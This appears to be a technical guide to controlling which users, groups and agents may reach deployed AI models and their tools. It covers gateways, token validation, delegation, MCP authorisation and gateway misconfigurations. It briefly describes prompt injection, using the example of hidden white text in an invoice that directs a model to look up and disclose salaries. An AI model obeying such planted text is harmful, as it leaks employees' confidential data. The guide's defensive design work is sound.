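# Controlling user and group access to deployed AI models with proxies and gateways

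## What it means to control access to a model from outside

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may use which resource, and in what way. An organisation that runs an AI model on its own servers, or rents one from a provider, has to decide, much as a database owner does, which people and programs may send the model requests, what they may get back, and which company data and systems the model may use on their behalf. One way to enforce these decisions is to send every request through a program that sits between the users and the model and can refuse or change the request. The general term for such a program is a gatekeeper. This method is non-invasive because it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) or its internal computation.

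A hypothetical company has HR, finance and engineering groups that share a general-purpose model. It also has an HR-finance model, which it trained further on HR and finance records so that staff could ask about pay bands, leave cases, budgets and supplier contracts. Both models can use a payroll lookup, a refund system and the code repository. Ana works in HR.

### Rights, roles and attributes

An access right specifies which subject may take which action on which resource, as in "Ana may call the HR-finance model" or "finance staff may issue refunds". *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, uses the same scheme but calls the resource an "object" and the action an "operation". The subject can be a person or an automated service that acts on behalf of a person or organisation with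 the authority to act, such as a script that queries the model for Ana overnight.

Enforcing an access right takes two steps. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. The first can work while the second fails, as when a gatekeeper checks every login correctly but lets all staff query payroll.

The oldest way to record access rights is a list of names for each resource. Hu and colleagues point out that such lists are static, and that users accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries. If Ana moved from finance to HR, her name may still be on the refund system's list. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches rights to roles instead. Ana has the rights of the "HR staff" role only while she holds that role.

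Roles work less well when a decision depends on several facts at once. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records that staff may open only from certain places and after recent privacy training. An administrator would need a separate role for each combination of facts, and would soon have many roles with very few people in each. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) instead decides whether to allow a request when it arrives, based on properties of the caller, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A hospital can write one rule that lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients, and a nurse practitioner who joins the department later gets access without anyone changing the rule. Ana's company could let HR staff call the HR-finance model only from a company laptop, and only if they have completed this year's data-protection course.

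RBAC and ABAC overlap. Hu and colleagues treat access control lists and roles as, in some ways, special cases of ABAC, since names and roles are also attributes. But the more attributes a rule uses, the more of them somebody has to keep up to date. Accountability also disappears if the system decides on attributes and keeps no record of the individual, because an investigator can then see that someone in HR looked up a salary but not who it was.

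### The parts of a deployed model

A deployed model accepts requests and returns answers at a network address called an endpoint. The text it receives with each request, called its context, consists of the user's question, the application's standing instructions, earlier messages in the conversation and any documents the application has added. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents when the user asks a question and adding them to the context.

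A tool is an outside function, such as a database query or a payment, that a model can request. The model only produces the request; another program runs the function and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for how models discover and call tools. Documents and tool results create a risk of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line of white text with an instruction to look up salaries and include them in the summary.

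Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen data, which changes its weights. The company made its HR-finance model this way. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained separately, that an operator can switch on or off in a larger model.

### One request, from Ana to the model and back

Ana wants to know the pay band for a job she is about to advertise. She types the question into the company's chat application, which sends it to a gateway with proof of her login, usually an access token (a signed, expiring statement of who she is and what she may access). The gateway is the enforcement point, the component that passes or blocks requests. It first checks the token and rejects the request if the token is forged or expired.

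The gateway must then check whether Ana may call this particular model. It could hold the rules itself, but many systems keep them in a separate decision point, which determines whether the call is allowed. The gateway then blocks or forwards the request accordingly. A company can run one central decision point or let each department run its own.

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, set out a standard format for this exchange, so that one vendor's gateway can work with another vendor's decision point. In Ana's case the gateway would send:

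- a subject: a user, with Ana's identifier and, as an extra property, her group
- an action: call
- a resource: a model, with the identifier of the HR-finance model
- optionally, the circumstances, such as the time of day or the location the request came from.

The standard's name for the optional field is "context", which has nothing to do with the model's context.

The decision point returns true or false. If it returns false, the gateway must block the request, and an error in evaluating a request also counts as false. The reply can include more than this value. Gazitt and colleagues give examples in which the administrator gets the number of the policy that failed while the user is told only that their privileges are insufficient, and in which the decision point requires a stronger login before approving the request. Their standard does not specify how the decision point reaches its answer.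 Many decision points store nothing about users and depend on the gateway for every relevant attribute, so if the gateway sends last year's group for Ana, the decision point may return the wrong answer even though it applies the rules correctly.

Once the decision point returns true, the gateway forwards the question to the model's endpoint, often using its own credential. With that credential, the model's server has no record of Ana. The model may answer directly or output a request for the payroll lookup. The lookup is a new action on a new resource, which Ana's permission to call the model does not cover, so the decision point must be queried again before the lookup runs. The standard allows several queries in one message. If a message combined queries for payroll lookup, refunds and the code repository, the decision point would return true, false and false for Ana, in that order.

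The answer then travels back through the gateway, which can log it, remove parts of it or block it before it reaches Ana's screen. The decision to let her call the model came before the model had produced any output, so it was based only on who she is and which model she wanted.

### Proxy, gateway or wrapper

Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, an introduction to the same standard, lists gateways, applications and backend systems as possible enforcement points. For AI models, an enforcement point can go in roughly three places, which differ in how much information is available to it.

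A reverse proxy accepts requests on behalf of the server behind it, forwards them and returns the responses. It can check a caller's credential and block the engineering group from the HR-finance model's address. But an ordinary reverse proxy does not interpret the body of a request, so it treats a question about a pay band the same as a question about the chief executive's salary.

An AI gateway does what a reverse proxy does and also handles the specific needs of model traffic. The line between the two is unclear. *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026), from Kubernetes, the open-source project for running software across many machines, uses the term for network infrastructure with added capabilities for AI workloads, not for a separate product category. A comment on the working group's proposal (2025) lists what ordinary web routing doesn't handle: billing by the token (the word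 fragments in which providers measure text), interfaces that differ between providers, and fallback to another model when one is down. According to TechTarget's *Use an AI gateway to secure AI models and applications*, gateways also log requests and responses and apply rules that block the transmission of confidential data. The article overstates their abilities when it says they route "only accurate data" to the cloud. A gateway can compare text with patterns or run it through a classifier, but neither method can establish that the text is true.

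A wrapper is code inside the application that surrounds each call to the model. It can use information that may never reach the network, such as which employee's file Ana has open. But it covers only the calls its own application makes, so an engineer with the endpoint's address and a working key can bypass it with a short script.

The position of any of these also limits what it can do. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses an airport as an example in its guidance on zero trust (an approach that doesn't trust a request just because of where on the network it comes from). Passengers go through one checkpoint into a boarding area, where they move around freely and everyone counts as trusted. A gatekeeper cannot apply policy beyond its own place in the flow of traffic, so NIST recommends moving it close to the resource and keeping the trusted area behind it as small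 as possible. If Ana's company has a gateway in front of the chat application and nothing between the models and the payroll database, the gateway cannot control the models' access to that database.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging a gatekeeper dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Keeping outsiders out was by then a fairly well understood problem. The unsolved problem was how to stop malicious users who were allowed on the system from reaching things they had no right to access. A company that gives all its staff the same model faces a similar problem.

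Anderson's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. A matrix can show the list, with subjects in the rows and resources in the columns. For Ana's company it might look like this:

| Group | General model | HR-finance model | Payroll lookup | Refunds | Code repository |
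|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR | call | call | read | none | none |
| Finance | call | call | none | issue | none |
| Engineering | call | none | none | none | read, write |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a matrix.

**It must always be invoked.** A gateway fails this requirement if the model's endpoint also accepts requests that bypass the gateway. Anderson allowed exemptions, but any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. A nightly reporting job with its own key to the HR-finance model would be such a program.

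**The gateway must be tamper-proof.** If engineers can edit its rules as part of their ordinary work, the "none" entries in their row of the table hold only as long as they choose not to change the rules.

**The mechanism must be small enough to verify.** Unless people can analyse and test it completely, they cannot know that it works in every case. Anderson applied this requirement to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Its supervisor program ran mostly with memory checks suspended, so the checks were not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not serve as the reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

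The same complaint applies to an AI gateway that also translates between providers, caches answers, counts tokens and balances load. Moving the rules into a separate decision point helps somewhat, because at least the rules can stay small. But the gateway still has to carry out each decision, and a fault in the gateway undoes it.

Anderson's reference monitor also depends on working authentication, physically secure machines and a line between user and system that nobody can interfere with. He saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit if its designers had not planned for security from the start, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add access control around a finished model. But he thought a query system could be made reasonably secure on the hardware of the day, provided that every reference to the database was checked, users could do nothing except query, and the system's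 builders and maintainers were trustworthy. An employee who can only send text to an endpoint and read the reply is close to that case. The comparison gets weaker once the model can run tools, because text that Ana sends, or that someone else has hidden in a document, can then set off actions much as a program would.

### What a right can cover

Access rights can apply to a model's endpoint, particular capabilities, tools, retrieved documents, or knowledge in the weights. How well a gatekeeper can enforce each right depends on what traffic passes through it.

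The request carries the caller's credential and the model's address, which are enough for the gatekeeper to control access to the endpoint. It can deny engineers access to the HR-finance model without reading their questions.

Some capabilities show up as settings in the request, such as the maximum length of the answer or an attached image, and a gateway that reads the request can check them as easily as it checks the address. Others depend on what the text is about. If the company wants only engineers to get program code from the general model, the gateway has to classify requests or answers as code-related from their wording, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

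A model calls a tool by producing a structured request with the tool's name and the values to use, such as the payroll lookup and an employee number. A gatekeeper between the model and the tool can check both against Ana's rights. The request does not show why the model made it, since it can be identical whether Ana wanted the lookup or an injected instruction caused it.

A document in a RAG system has a name, an owner and a list of permitted readers until it is retrieved, so a gatekeeper at that point can leave out whatever the user may not read. Filtering is harder after the application has combined the retrieved passages into one long text. Unless the application also passes on the source of each passage, a gateway in front of the model receives the text without its permissions.

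Knowledge in the weights is the hardest to control. Suppose Ana asks the HR-finance model why the company's largest supplier got longer payment terms, which only finance staff are supposed to know. The model learned about the contract in fine-tuning and gives her the reason. It opened no document and ran no tool, so an enforcement point had no separate step to stop. The gatekeeper has only Ana's question and the model's answer, and neither identifies the training records behind the answer. It can search the answer for the supplier's name or sums of money, which will catch some cases, but a paraphrase can get through, and the same filter may block a harmless answer about a well-known supplier. It can reliably keep the information from Ana only by refusing her the whole model, including the HR records she needs for her work. The access matrix treats the HR-finance model as a single column,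 without a separate one for the finance records inside it.

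## Identifying users, groups and software agents

The gateway relies on an identity provider, such as Okta or Keycloak, to identify Ana as a member of HR, because it can't determine this from her question. The identity provider holds the company's user accounts and checks logins.

### From sign-in to role

When Ana opens the chat application, it sends her browser to the identity provider's sign-in page. She enters her password there, so the application never receives it. The identity provider then issues tokens under two related standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a person authorise one program to use another service on their behalf. OpenID Connect adds authentication to OAuth. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* specifies how to pass facts about the user as claims, which are named fields in a token.

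The application uses an ID token to find out who has signed in, and sends an access token to the services it calls. The two look alike. In an example pair from Authelia's *OpenID Connect 1.0 Nuances*, both tokens have the same user and expiry time but different audiences (the audience is the service for which the provider issued the token). Ana's access token for the gateway could contain these claims:

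| Claim | Ana's value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the company's identity provider | who issued the token |
| sub | user-4821 | a stable identifier for Ana |
| groups | hr-staff | her groups at the time of issue |
| aud | model-gateway | the intended audience |
| iat | 09:00 | time of issue |
| exp | 10:00 | expiry |

A user's token may not list their groups unless an administrator configures it to. LiteLLM's *Claude Code with Okta SSO (JWT Auth)*, a guide to connecting an AI gateway to Okta, includes an extra step for adding the groups claim.

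The identity provider signs the token with a private key that only it holds. The gateway downloads the matching public key and uses it to verify that the signature fits exactly this text. If Ana changed "hr-staff" to "finance-staff", the signature would no longer match. Connect2id's *How to validate an OpenID Connect ID token* gives a sequence of checks for ID tokens, and a gateway can treat access tokens in much the same way:

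1. Check that the token uses the expected signing algorithm.
2. Verify the signature.
3. Check that the issuer is the company's identity provider, that the audience is the gateway and that the token hasn't expired.

A gateway can easily skip part of the last step. LiteLLM's *Identity provider setup* warns that its gateway checks the issuer and the audience only if the administrator has set the expected values. Without an audience check, the gateway would also accept a token that the same provider issued to Ana for the canteen's booking system. Whoever runs the booking system could then use her token to call the models.

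The gateway still has to translate the claims into its own roles. An example in LiteLLM's *Control Model Access with OIDC (Azure AD/Keycloak/etc.)* maps the token role "basic_user" to the gateway role "internal_user", which can use only one model. The names in the token must match those in the gateway's mapping. If someone renames "hr-staff" to "people-team" at the identity provider without updating the gateway, the mapping stops working for the whole department.

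In the Okta setup, the gateway has no record of Ana until her first request, when it creates one from her token. The administrator therefore doesn't have to add every employee by hand. The list of people who can get a token for the gateway, which is kept at the identity provider, also controls access.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

Many programs skip the sign-in and use a static API key, a long string that they send with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on identity for AI agents, argues that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can call the service. Static keys also tend to give broad access, and people leave them in configuration files and logs.

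A gateway can keep the model provider's real key hidden from users and issue each user or team a virtual key with its own list of models, budget and rate limit. An administrator can then cancel one key without affecting the others. However, anyone who copies a virtual key can use it unless the gateway ties it to a login.

LiteLLM's *Map identities to Virtual Keys* describes how a gateway can link a user's identity to a virtual key. When Ana sends her access token, the gateway looks up the key linked to her identifier and applies that key's permissions. She never handles the key. The administrator must choose a token claim that identifies Ana. If the gateway uses the chat application's identifier instead, it treats everyone who uses the application as the same caller. By default, the gateway applies its ordinary token rules to callers with no linked key, but the administrator can have it reject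 them instead.

Access tokens expire automatically, but they are usually bearer tokens, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. NIST recommends an OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) to protect against many kinds of token theft. DPoP requires the sender to prove that it holds a particular private key, so a copied token alone is not enough.

When a program runs unattended, such as a nightly reporting job, nobody is there to enter a password. OAuth lets the program sign in under its own identity. Authelia notes that the subject of the resulting token should normally be the program's own identifier, so an auditor shouldn't mistake it for a person's.

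Services can also identify themselves with certificates. An authority that the company trusts signs a certificate linking the service's name to a public key. When the reporting job connects, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key without sending that key. Issuing a certificate to every program by hand would be slow and error-prone. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, and its implementation SPIRE as one way to identify agents.

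| Credential | What it identifies | If someone copies it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | the account that owns it | anyone can use it | when someone cancels it |
| Virtual key | a user, team or service at the gateway | anyone can use it, within its limits | when someone cancels it, or at expiry if it has one |
| OpenID Connect access token | a user, or a program signed in as itself | anyone can use it until expiry, unless DPoP protects it | at expiry |
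| Service certificate | a program | useless without the private key | at expiry, or earlier if the authority revokes it and services check |

For Ana's company, tokens suit the employees and certificates suit the reporting job. The company will probably still need at least one static key, because the gateway has to identify itself to the model provider.

### One key for the whole company

In the Okta guide, the gateway verifies each developer's own token and records that developer's usage and spending. It then calls Anthropic's models with a single key from its own configuration. LiteLLM says the setup is the same for 10 developers or 10,000, and in either case Anthropic receives requests from one customer.

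The provider therefore can't enforce a rule about HR staff. Its logs show that the company sent a question about a salary at 10:14. Only the gateway's logs show that Ana sent it, and if someone deletes them or logging was never switched on, the provider can't identify her. If the provider suspends the key because one employee misused a model, everyone behind the gateway loses access.

The same thing can happen inside the company. If the chat application sends all requests to the gateway with the application's own key, the gateway can identify only the application. It can apply user-level rules only if the application passes on Ana's identity.

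### When to trust a forwarded name

An application can pass a user's identity to a gateway in an HTTP header, a named line of text sent with a web request. Trend Micro offers this in its AI proxy, a gateway that companies can place between their own applications and several models. The application adds a header called X-Authenticated-User with the user's account name, which looks like an email address. The gateway looks up the name and applies the rules for that user or group.

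The option is off by default, and while it is off, the gateway applies only rules based on network addresses. For those rules to work, the server in front has to add each user's address to another header, X-Forwarded-For. If the administrator turns on X-Authenticated-User and a request arrives without it, the gateway applies "any user or IP-based" rule to the traffic, according to the documentation. The documentation doesn't mention rejecting the request, so a company that wants to block requests without a user's name would have to test whether the gateway does so.

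Trend Micro's instructions also describe no check on the name itself. The header contains no signature, so an engineer who can reach the gateway directly could write Ana's name in it and get her rights. The gateway can trust the name only under these conditions:

- The application has authenticated the user, for example with the token checks above.
- The gateway accepts connections only from that application, which can prove its identity with a certificate.
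- The application removes any X-Authenticated-User header that the user sent and writes its own.
- The connection is encrypted, so that nobody on the network can change the name on the way. Trend Micro's proxy listens on unencrypted HTTP by default and offers HTTPS as an option.

Forwarding a signed token instead of a bare name avoids most of this, because the gateway can verify the signature itself. The token's audience must be the gateway, so the application can't forward just any token it has.

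### An agent that acts for Ana

Suppose Ana asks an HR assistant to prepare a report on starting salaries. The assistant is an agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of steps, one of which is to look up payroll data. If the agent uses only its own account, the payroll system can't distinguish requests made for Ana from those made for an engineer, and someone may use the agent's broader permissions to get data they couldn't access themselves.

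Ana could give the agent her password. NIST says this has quickly become common, but objects that nobody can then hold the right person or program accountable. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* gives the example of a log entry that records Alice as approving a wire transfer. Because an agent had her password in its configuration, the entry doesn't prove that she approved it.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, describe two better arrangements. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only Ana. The payroll system can't distinguish the agent from her, although the token can still limit which rights the agent has and for how long. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token contains both. The exchange for Ana's report would go like this:

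1. The agent receives Ana's access token with her request.
2. It sends this token to the authorisation server, the part of the identity provider that issues tokens. It adds a token for itself and asks for read access to the payroll lookup.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a claim called "may_act" that names the agent as eligible.
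4. The server issues a new token for the payroll lookup.

The main claims in the new token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "hr-assistant" },
  "aud": "payroll-lookup",
  "scope": "read"
}
```

The "act" claim identifies the agent as the current actor, so the payroll system can require both Ana and the HR assistant to have permission, and it can log both. If the agent sends only Ana's token in step 2, the result can only be impersonation, not delegation. Impersonation has the practical advantage that an older payroll system that expects one user per request can accept the token without changes.

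The agent should request as little access as possible, because a request that lists several services and several scopes (kinds of access) covers every combination of them. If the agent lists "read" and "issue" for both the payroll lookup and the refund system, it requests four rights, including permission to issue refunds, which the report doesn't need.

The authorisation server should also authenticate the program requesting the exchange. Jones and colleagues point out that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

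When one agent calls another, the token can contain the whole chain, with each earlier actor nested inside the next. The standard makes earlier actors informational only, so the payroll system must ignore them when it decides on access. If Ana's assistant hands the job to a reporting agent, the decision depends on Ana and the reporting agent. An auditor can later see the assistant's part in the log, but a rule that bars the assistant from payroll won't stop the reporting agent's request. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the context along such chains so that rights shrink with each step.

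### Token rules in the Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly reach their tools through MCP, in which an MCP server offers tools and an MCP client calls them for the agent. The revision of 28 July 2026 was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. That revision has stricter token rules than OAuth token exchange, which leaves most choices about tokens to each deployment.

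Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the target server whenever it requests a token. The server must check that each token was issued for it and reject any other. If Ana's assistant uses a calendar server and a payroll server, an attacker who takes over the calendar server cannot use the tokens collected there to access the payroll server.

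The specification also forbids a server from passing on a token it receives. If the payroll server needs data from the salary database, it must not send the database the token it got from Ana's assistant. It needs a separate token from the authorisation server that the database trusts, which it can get through a token exchange like the one above. Without this rule, the database would have to accept tokens meant for another service, which would defeat the purpose of the audience check.

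The July revision also tightened the rules for clients. An attacker who controls one authorisation server could trick a client that works with several into sending it another server's code or token. Clients must now check the issuer's name when a response includes it, and Model Context Protocol (2026) bars them from reusing their own credentials with a different authorisation server.

These rules have gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) defines it only for servers that communicate over HTTP. The procedure therefore doesn't cover a tool server that runs on Ana's laptop and exchanges text directly with the agent. Audience limits work only if the authorisation server supports them. Short token lifetimes are only recommended, so a server that follows all the mandatory rules can still accept a token that lasts a month.

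### NIST's project on agent identity

In a draft concept paper from February 2026, Booth and colleagues propose a NIST project to apply existing standards to agents inside companies. The candidates include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP. NIST plans to produce a practical guide with working examples from its laboratories.

Much of the paper consists of open questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its identity to the person who approves the action, and how to set minimal rights for a program whose steps nobody can fully predict. Another question concerns data that an agent has combined from several sources, because a user may have permission to read each source but not to see what they reveal together. The project excludes RAG, models that use only their training data, and agents from untrusted outside sources.

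*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), now summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. In its August post, NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates them. It also warns against relying too much on human approval, since people who get constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading. This advice is sound, but a company that deploys agents now will have to settle many of the details itself.

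### When Ana leaves HR

A token records Ana's groups at the time of issue, and her groups can change before it expires. Suppose the chat application receives a token for her at 9:00, just before an administrator moves her from HR to engineering. If the token lasts 60 minutes, which is Okta's default for access tokens, it still lists her in HR until 10:00.

If the gateway checks only the signature and the claims, it will accept the token until 10:00, because the signature is genuine and the token still lists "hr-staff". Ana can therefore keep calling the HR-finance model for an hour after losing the right to do so. Her next token should contain her new group, provided the identity provider looks up her groups again when it renews the token.

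In a live revocation check, which OAuth calls introspection, the gateway also queries the identity provider to see whether the token is still valid. If it does this for every request, Ana's first request after the change fails, but only if the identity provider revoked her token when her group changed. A check that looks only for closed accounts would let her through, because she is still an employee with a valid login. Alternatively, the gateway can ignore the groups in the token and look up her current ones.

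The live check adds a network call to each request. If 2,000 employees each send 30 requests an hour, the identity provider has to handle 60,000 checks an hour, or about 17 a second. At 20 milliseconds per check, Ana wouldn't notice the delay on a single question, but an agent that makes 200 calls in a row would take four seconds longer. The gateway also depends on the identity provider for every request. During a provider outage, the gateway must either refuse everyone or accept tokens whose status it can't check.

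Saving each result for five minutes is a compromise. The table compares the three settings, on the assumption that the identity provider revokes the token as soon as Ana's group changes:

| Gateway's check | Ana's HR rights end | Live checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and claims only | at 10:00 | none |
| Live check, result saved for five minutes | by 9:05 | up to 24,000 |
| Live check for every request | at 9:00 | 60,000 |

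Five-minute tokens without a live check would also end her rights by 9:05. The load on the identity provider would be similar, because each active user would need a new token up to 12 times an hour.

Delegation can extend the delay. If Ana's agent exchanges her token at 9:50 for a one-hour payroll token, the agent may be able to read payroll until 10:50. Jones and colleagues say that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and that revoking the first doesn't automatically revoke the second. In one of their examples, the new token expires about 50 minutes after the original.

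With virtual keys, a user's old permissions may never end automatically. In LiteLLM's mapping, Ana's permissions come from the key linked to her identifier, which stays the same when she changes department. Even if she presents a new token that correctly lists her as an engineer, the gateway still applies her key's HR permissions. An administrator has to change that key's permissions or link her to another key. After a new link is made, the gateway may keep using the old one for up to five minutes, because it caches each mapping for that long by default.

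## Granting or refusing access to a model endpoint

Once the gateway has verified Ana's token, the rules have to determine whether she may call the model she asked for. The procedure is short enough to write in pseudocode:

```
decide(request):
    caller = identity from the verified token
    model  = the deployment that will actually serve request.model
    action = request.action              # view, call or change

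    decision = REFUSE                    # the default
    if caller is known:
        rules = all rules that match caller, action and model
        if some rule permits and no rule forbids:
            decision = ALLOW

    log(time, caller, request.model, model, action, decision)
    return decision
```

The gateway refuses access by default, so nobody can call a new model until someone writes a rule for it. The log records refusals as well as approvals, so an auditor can see, for example, that an engineer tried to call the HR-finance model 40 times last week. It also records the model name in the request and the deployment that name maps to, since the two can differ.

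### One policy in roles, attributes and code

In RBAC, the company's policy for its two models could look like this:

```
hr-staff:           call general, call hr-finance
finance-staff:      call general, call hr-finance
engineering-staff:  call general
model-admin:        change general, change hr-finance
```

The last role lets an administrator replace or delete the HR-finance model without asking it about salaries.

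The ABAC version can add conditions. Any employee may call the general model. HR and finance staff may call the HR-finance model if they meet the laptop and training conditions from the earlier example. An administrator may change a model if their job title is on a list.

The rule for the HR-finance model is easy to write in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon:

```
permit (
  principal,
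  action == Action::"call",
  resource == Model::"hr-finance"
)
when {
  ["hr", "finance"].contains(principal.department) &&
  context.companyLaptop &&
  principal.trainingYear == context.year
};
```

The principal is the caller, and "context" again means the circumstances of the request. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does.

The choice between permit and forbid matters when data is missing. If a new employee has no training record, Cedar can't evaluate the last condition, so it skips the whole rule and the employee gets no access. If the company had instead permitted everyone in HR and written a separate forbid rule for people without this year's training, Cedar would skip the forbid rule and give the new employee access. Cedar can check rules against a declared data format beforehand, which catches this mistake if the format marks the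 training year as optional.

### Cloudera, OpenSearch and LiteLLM

Cloudera sells a data platform on which companies can host models. Its *Configuring fine-grained access control for Model Endpoints* defines three levels of access to an endpoint for users and groups. "View" lets them see the endpoint and its metadata, and "Access" lets them send it requests. "Manage" lets them do both and also modify or delete the endpoint, so the company couldn't reproduce its model-admin role with this level. A gateway called Knox checks the caller's login and general role, and then a separate policy service, Ranger, checks the caller's rights to the particular endpoint.

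Administrators can change these rights through an API. In an example from Cloudera's *Managing Model Endpoint Permissions using API*, all ordinary machine-learning users can view an endpoint, but only one named user has the "Access" level. To revoke a right, the administrator must specify the exact permission and user or group. If Ana has "Access" both individually and through her group, she keeps her individual right when the administrator revokes the group's.

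OpenSearch is a search engine that can also run models or connect to outside ones. OpenSearch's *Model access control* attaches rights to a model group, which contains all versions of one model, so a new version gets the same restrictions. A group can be public, private to its owner and the administrators, or restricted to users who share one of its backend roles. These roles usually come from the company's directory or login system.

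The person who creates a model group remains its owner, and owners can always use a restricted group. If Ana created the group for the HR-finance model and then moved to engineering, she would still have access. OpenSearch also has hidden models, which ordinary users and administrators can call but not inspect, the reverse of Cloudera's "View" level.

LiteLLM's gateway attaches access rights to the caller. Each virtual key has a list of models, and the team it belongs to can have one too. According to LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works*, a request with a team's key must pass the checks for both the key and the team, plus any restriction on that member of the team. If Ana's key lists only the general model and her team lists only the HR-finance model, she can call neither. Administrators can also define access groups, which are named sets of models, and some of these can grant a key models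 outside its team's list, so an auditor can't determine access from the two lists alone.

A key can also give its holder more than access to models. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* warns that a key owned by a gateway administrator can create and change other keys unless someone limits its routes. An administrator who uses a personal key for a nightly reporting job gives the job that power too.

The three products differ most in where they store a right, but they have similar defaults:

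| | Cloudera | OpenSearch | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the right is | on the endpoint | on the model group | on the key, team or team member |
| Possible rights | view, access, manage | use of the group, with separate roles for read-only and full access | call the listed models |
| Before anyone sets restrictions | anyone with a general machine-learning role passes the check | every user of the cluster can access every model | an empty list imposes no restriction at that level |

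None of these defaults matches the refusal in the pseudocode. In LiteLLM, if an HR team's model list is empty and its members' keys also have empty lists, those members can call every model on the gateway, including one that finance adds next month. A company should therefore test the restrictions with an account that should be refused access.

### Rate limits and budgets

Gateways usually also limit how much a caller can use a model. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes limits on requests per minute, tokens per minute, simultaneous requests and spending.

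Suppose the HR team is limited to 60 requests and 100,000 tokens a minute. Ana's agent sends 20 requests at once, each with 6,000 tokens of input and a maximum answer length of 2,000 tokens. The length of the answers isn't known in advance, so the gateway reserves 8,000 tokens for each request. Twelve requests reserve 96,000 tokens. A thirteenth would bring the total to 104,000, so the gateway refuses the last eight, although the team is well below 60 requests. If the 12 answers are 500 tokens each, the team has used 78,000 tokens, and the agent can send two more requests in the same minute.

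If a request doesn't include a maximum length, the gateway reserves an estimated amount. When the estimate is too low, many simultaneous requests can each pass the check but together exceed the limit.

Spending limits work similarly. At hypothetical prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, each of these requests costs 2.55 cents, so a key's daily budget of $10 covers about 392 of them. LiteLLM can combine a daily and a monthly budget on one key, so that a faulty script can't use up the month's budget in a day.

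These numbers hold only if all copies of the gateway share their counts. LiteLLM's *Production rollout* notes that without Redis, a fast shared data store, each copy enforces limits independently. With four copies, the HR team could use up to 400,000 tokens a minute.

A quota limits the damage from a stolen key or a runaway agent. It does little to protect an individual secret, because a user can ask for the chief executive's salary in a single question that costs only a few cents.

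### When another model answers

Gateways often send a request to a different model from the one the caller named. For example, an engineer might paste an error log into a question for the general model. If the log is too long for that model, the gateway can fall back to another with a larger context window. If that is the HR-finance model, the engineer gets an answer from a model that the policy denies them.

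According to LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, earlier releases of the gateway would fall back to another model even if the caller had no right to use it. LiteLLM now checks the rights of the key, team and project before it tries each fallback and skips any model the caller may not use. If none is left, the caller gets the first model's error message. The gateway from ngrok, a networking company, also requires the key to allow every model in a fallback request.

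Administrators can turn off LiteLLM's check, and a company that relied on the old behaviour may be tempted to do so after an upgrade. The check also doesn't apply to requests without a virtual key, such as the gateway's own health checks. It is unclear from the documentation whether this exemption includes employees who sign in with an access token and have no linked key, so a company that uses such tokens would need to test this.

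Quotas can also redirect requests. By default, when a team exceeds its rate limit for a model that has a fallback, LiteLLM sends the request to the fallback, where the per-model limit doesn't apply. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes another setting that silently switches to a different model when a key has spent its budget for the first. The setting requires the new model to be within budget, but the document doesn't mention checking whether the caller is allowed to use it.

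Aliases can cause the same problem even when there is no error or limit. LiteLLM can map a model name in a request to a different model for a particular key. Even without an alias, LiteLLM grants access to a named model group, which can contain several deployments. If an administrator adds the HR-finance deployment to the group called "general", every engineer can reach it without any change to the access rules. The pseudocode therefore checks the deployment that will serve the request. The company should also treat a change to the routing table as a change to access rights and have the same people approve it.

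LiteLLM's spending log records the model group that the caller requested, the one that answered and the number of fallbacks. An auditor can search it for engineers' requests that the HR-finance model answered, although rows logged before this feature was added lack the information.

### Caches shared between groups

A prompt cache saves the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the model can reuse those calculations and begin its answer sooner. The faster start can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

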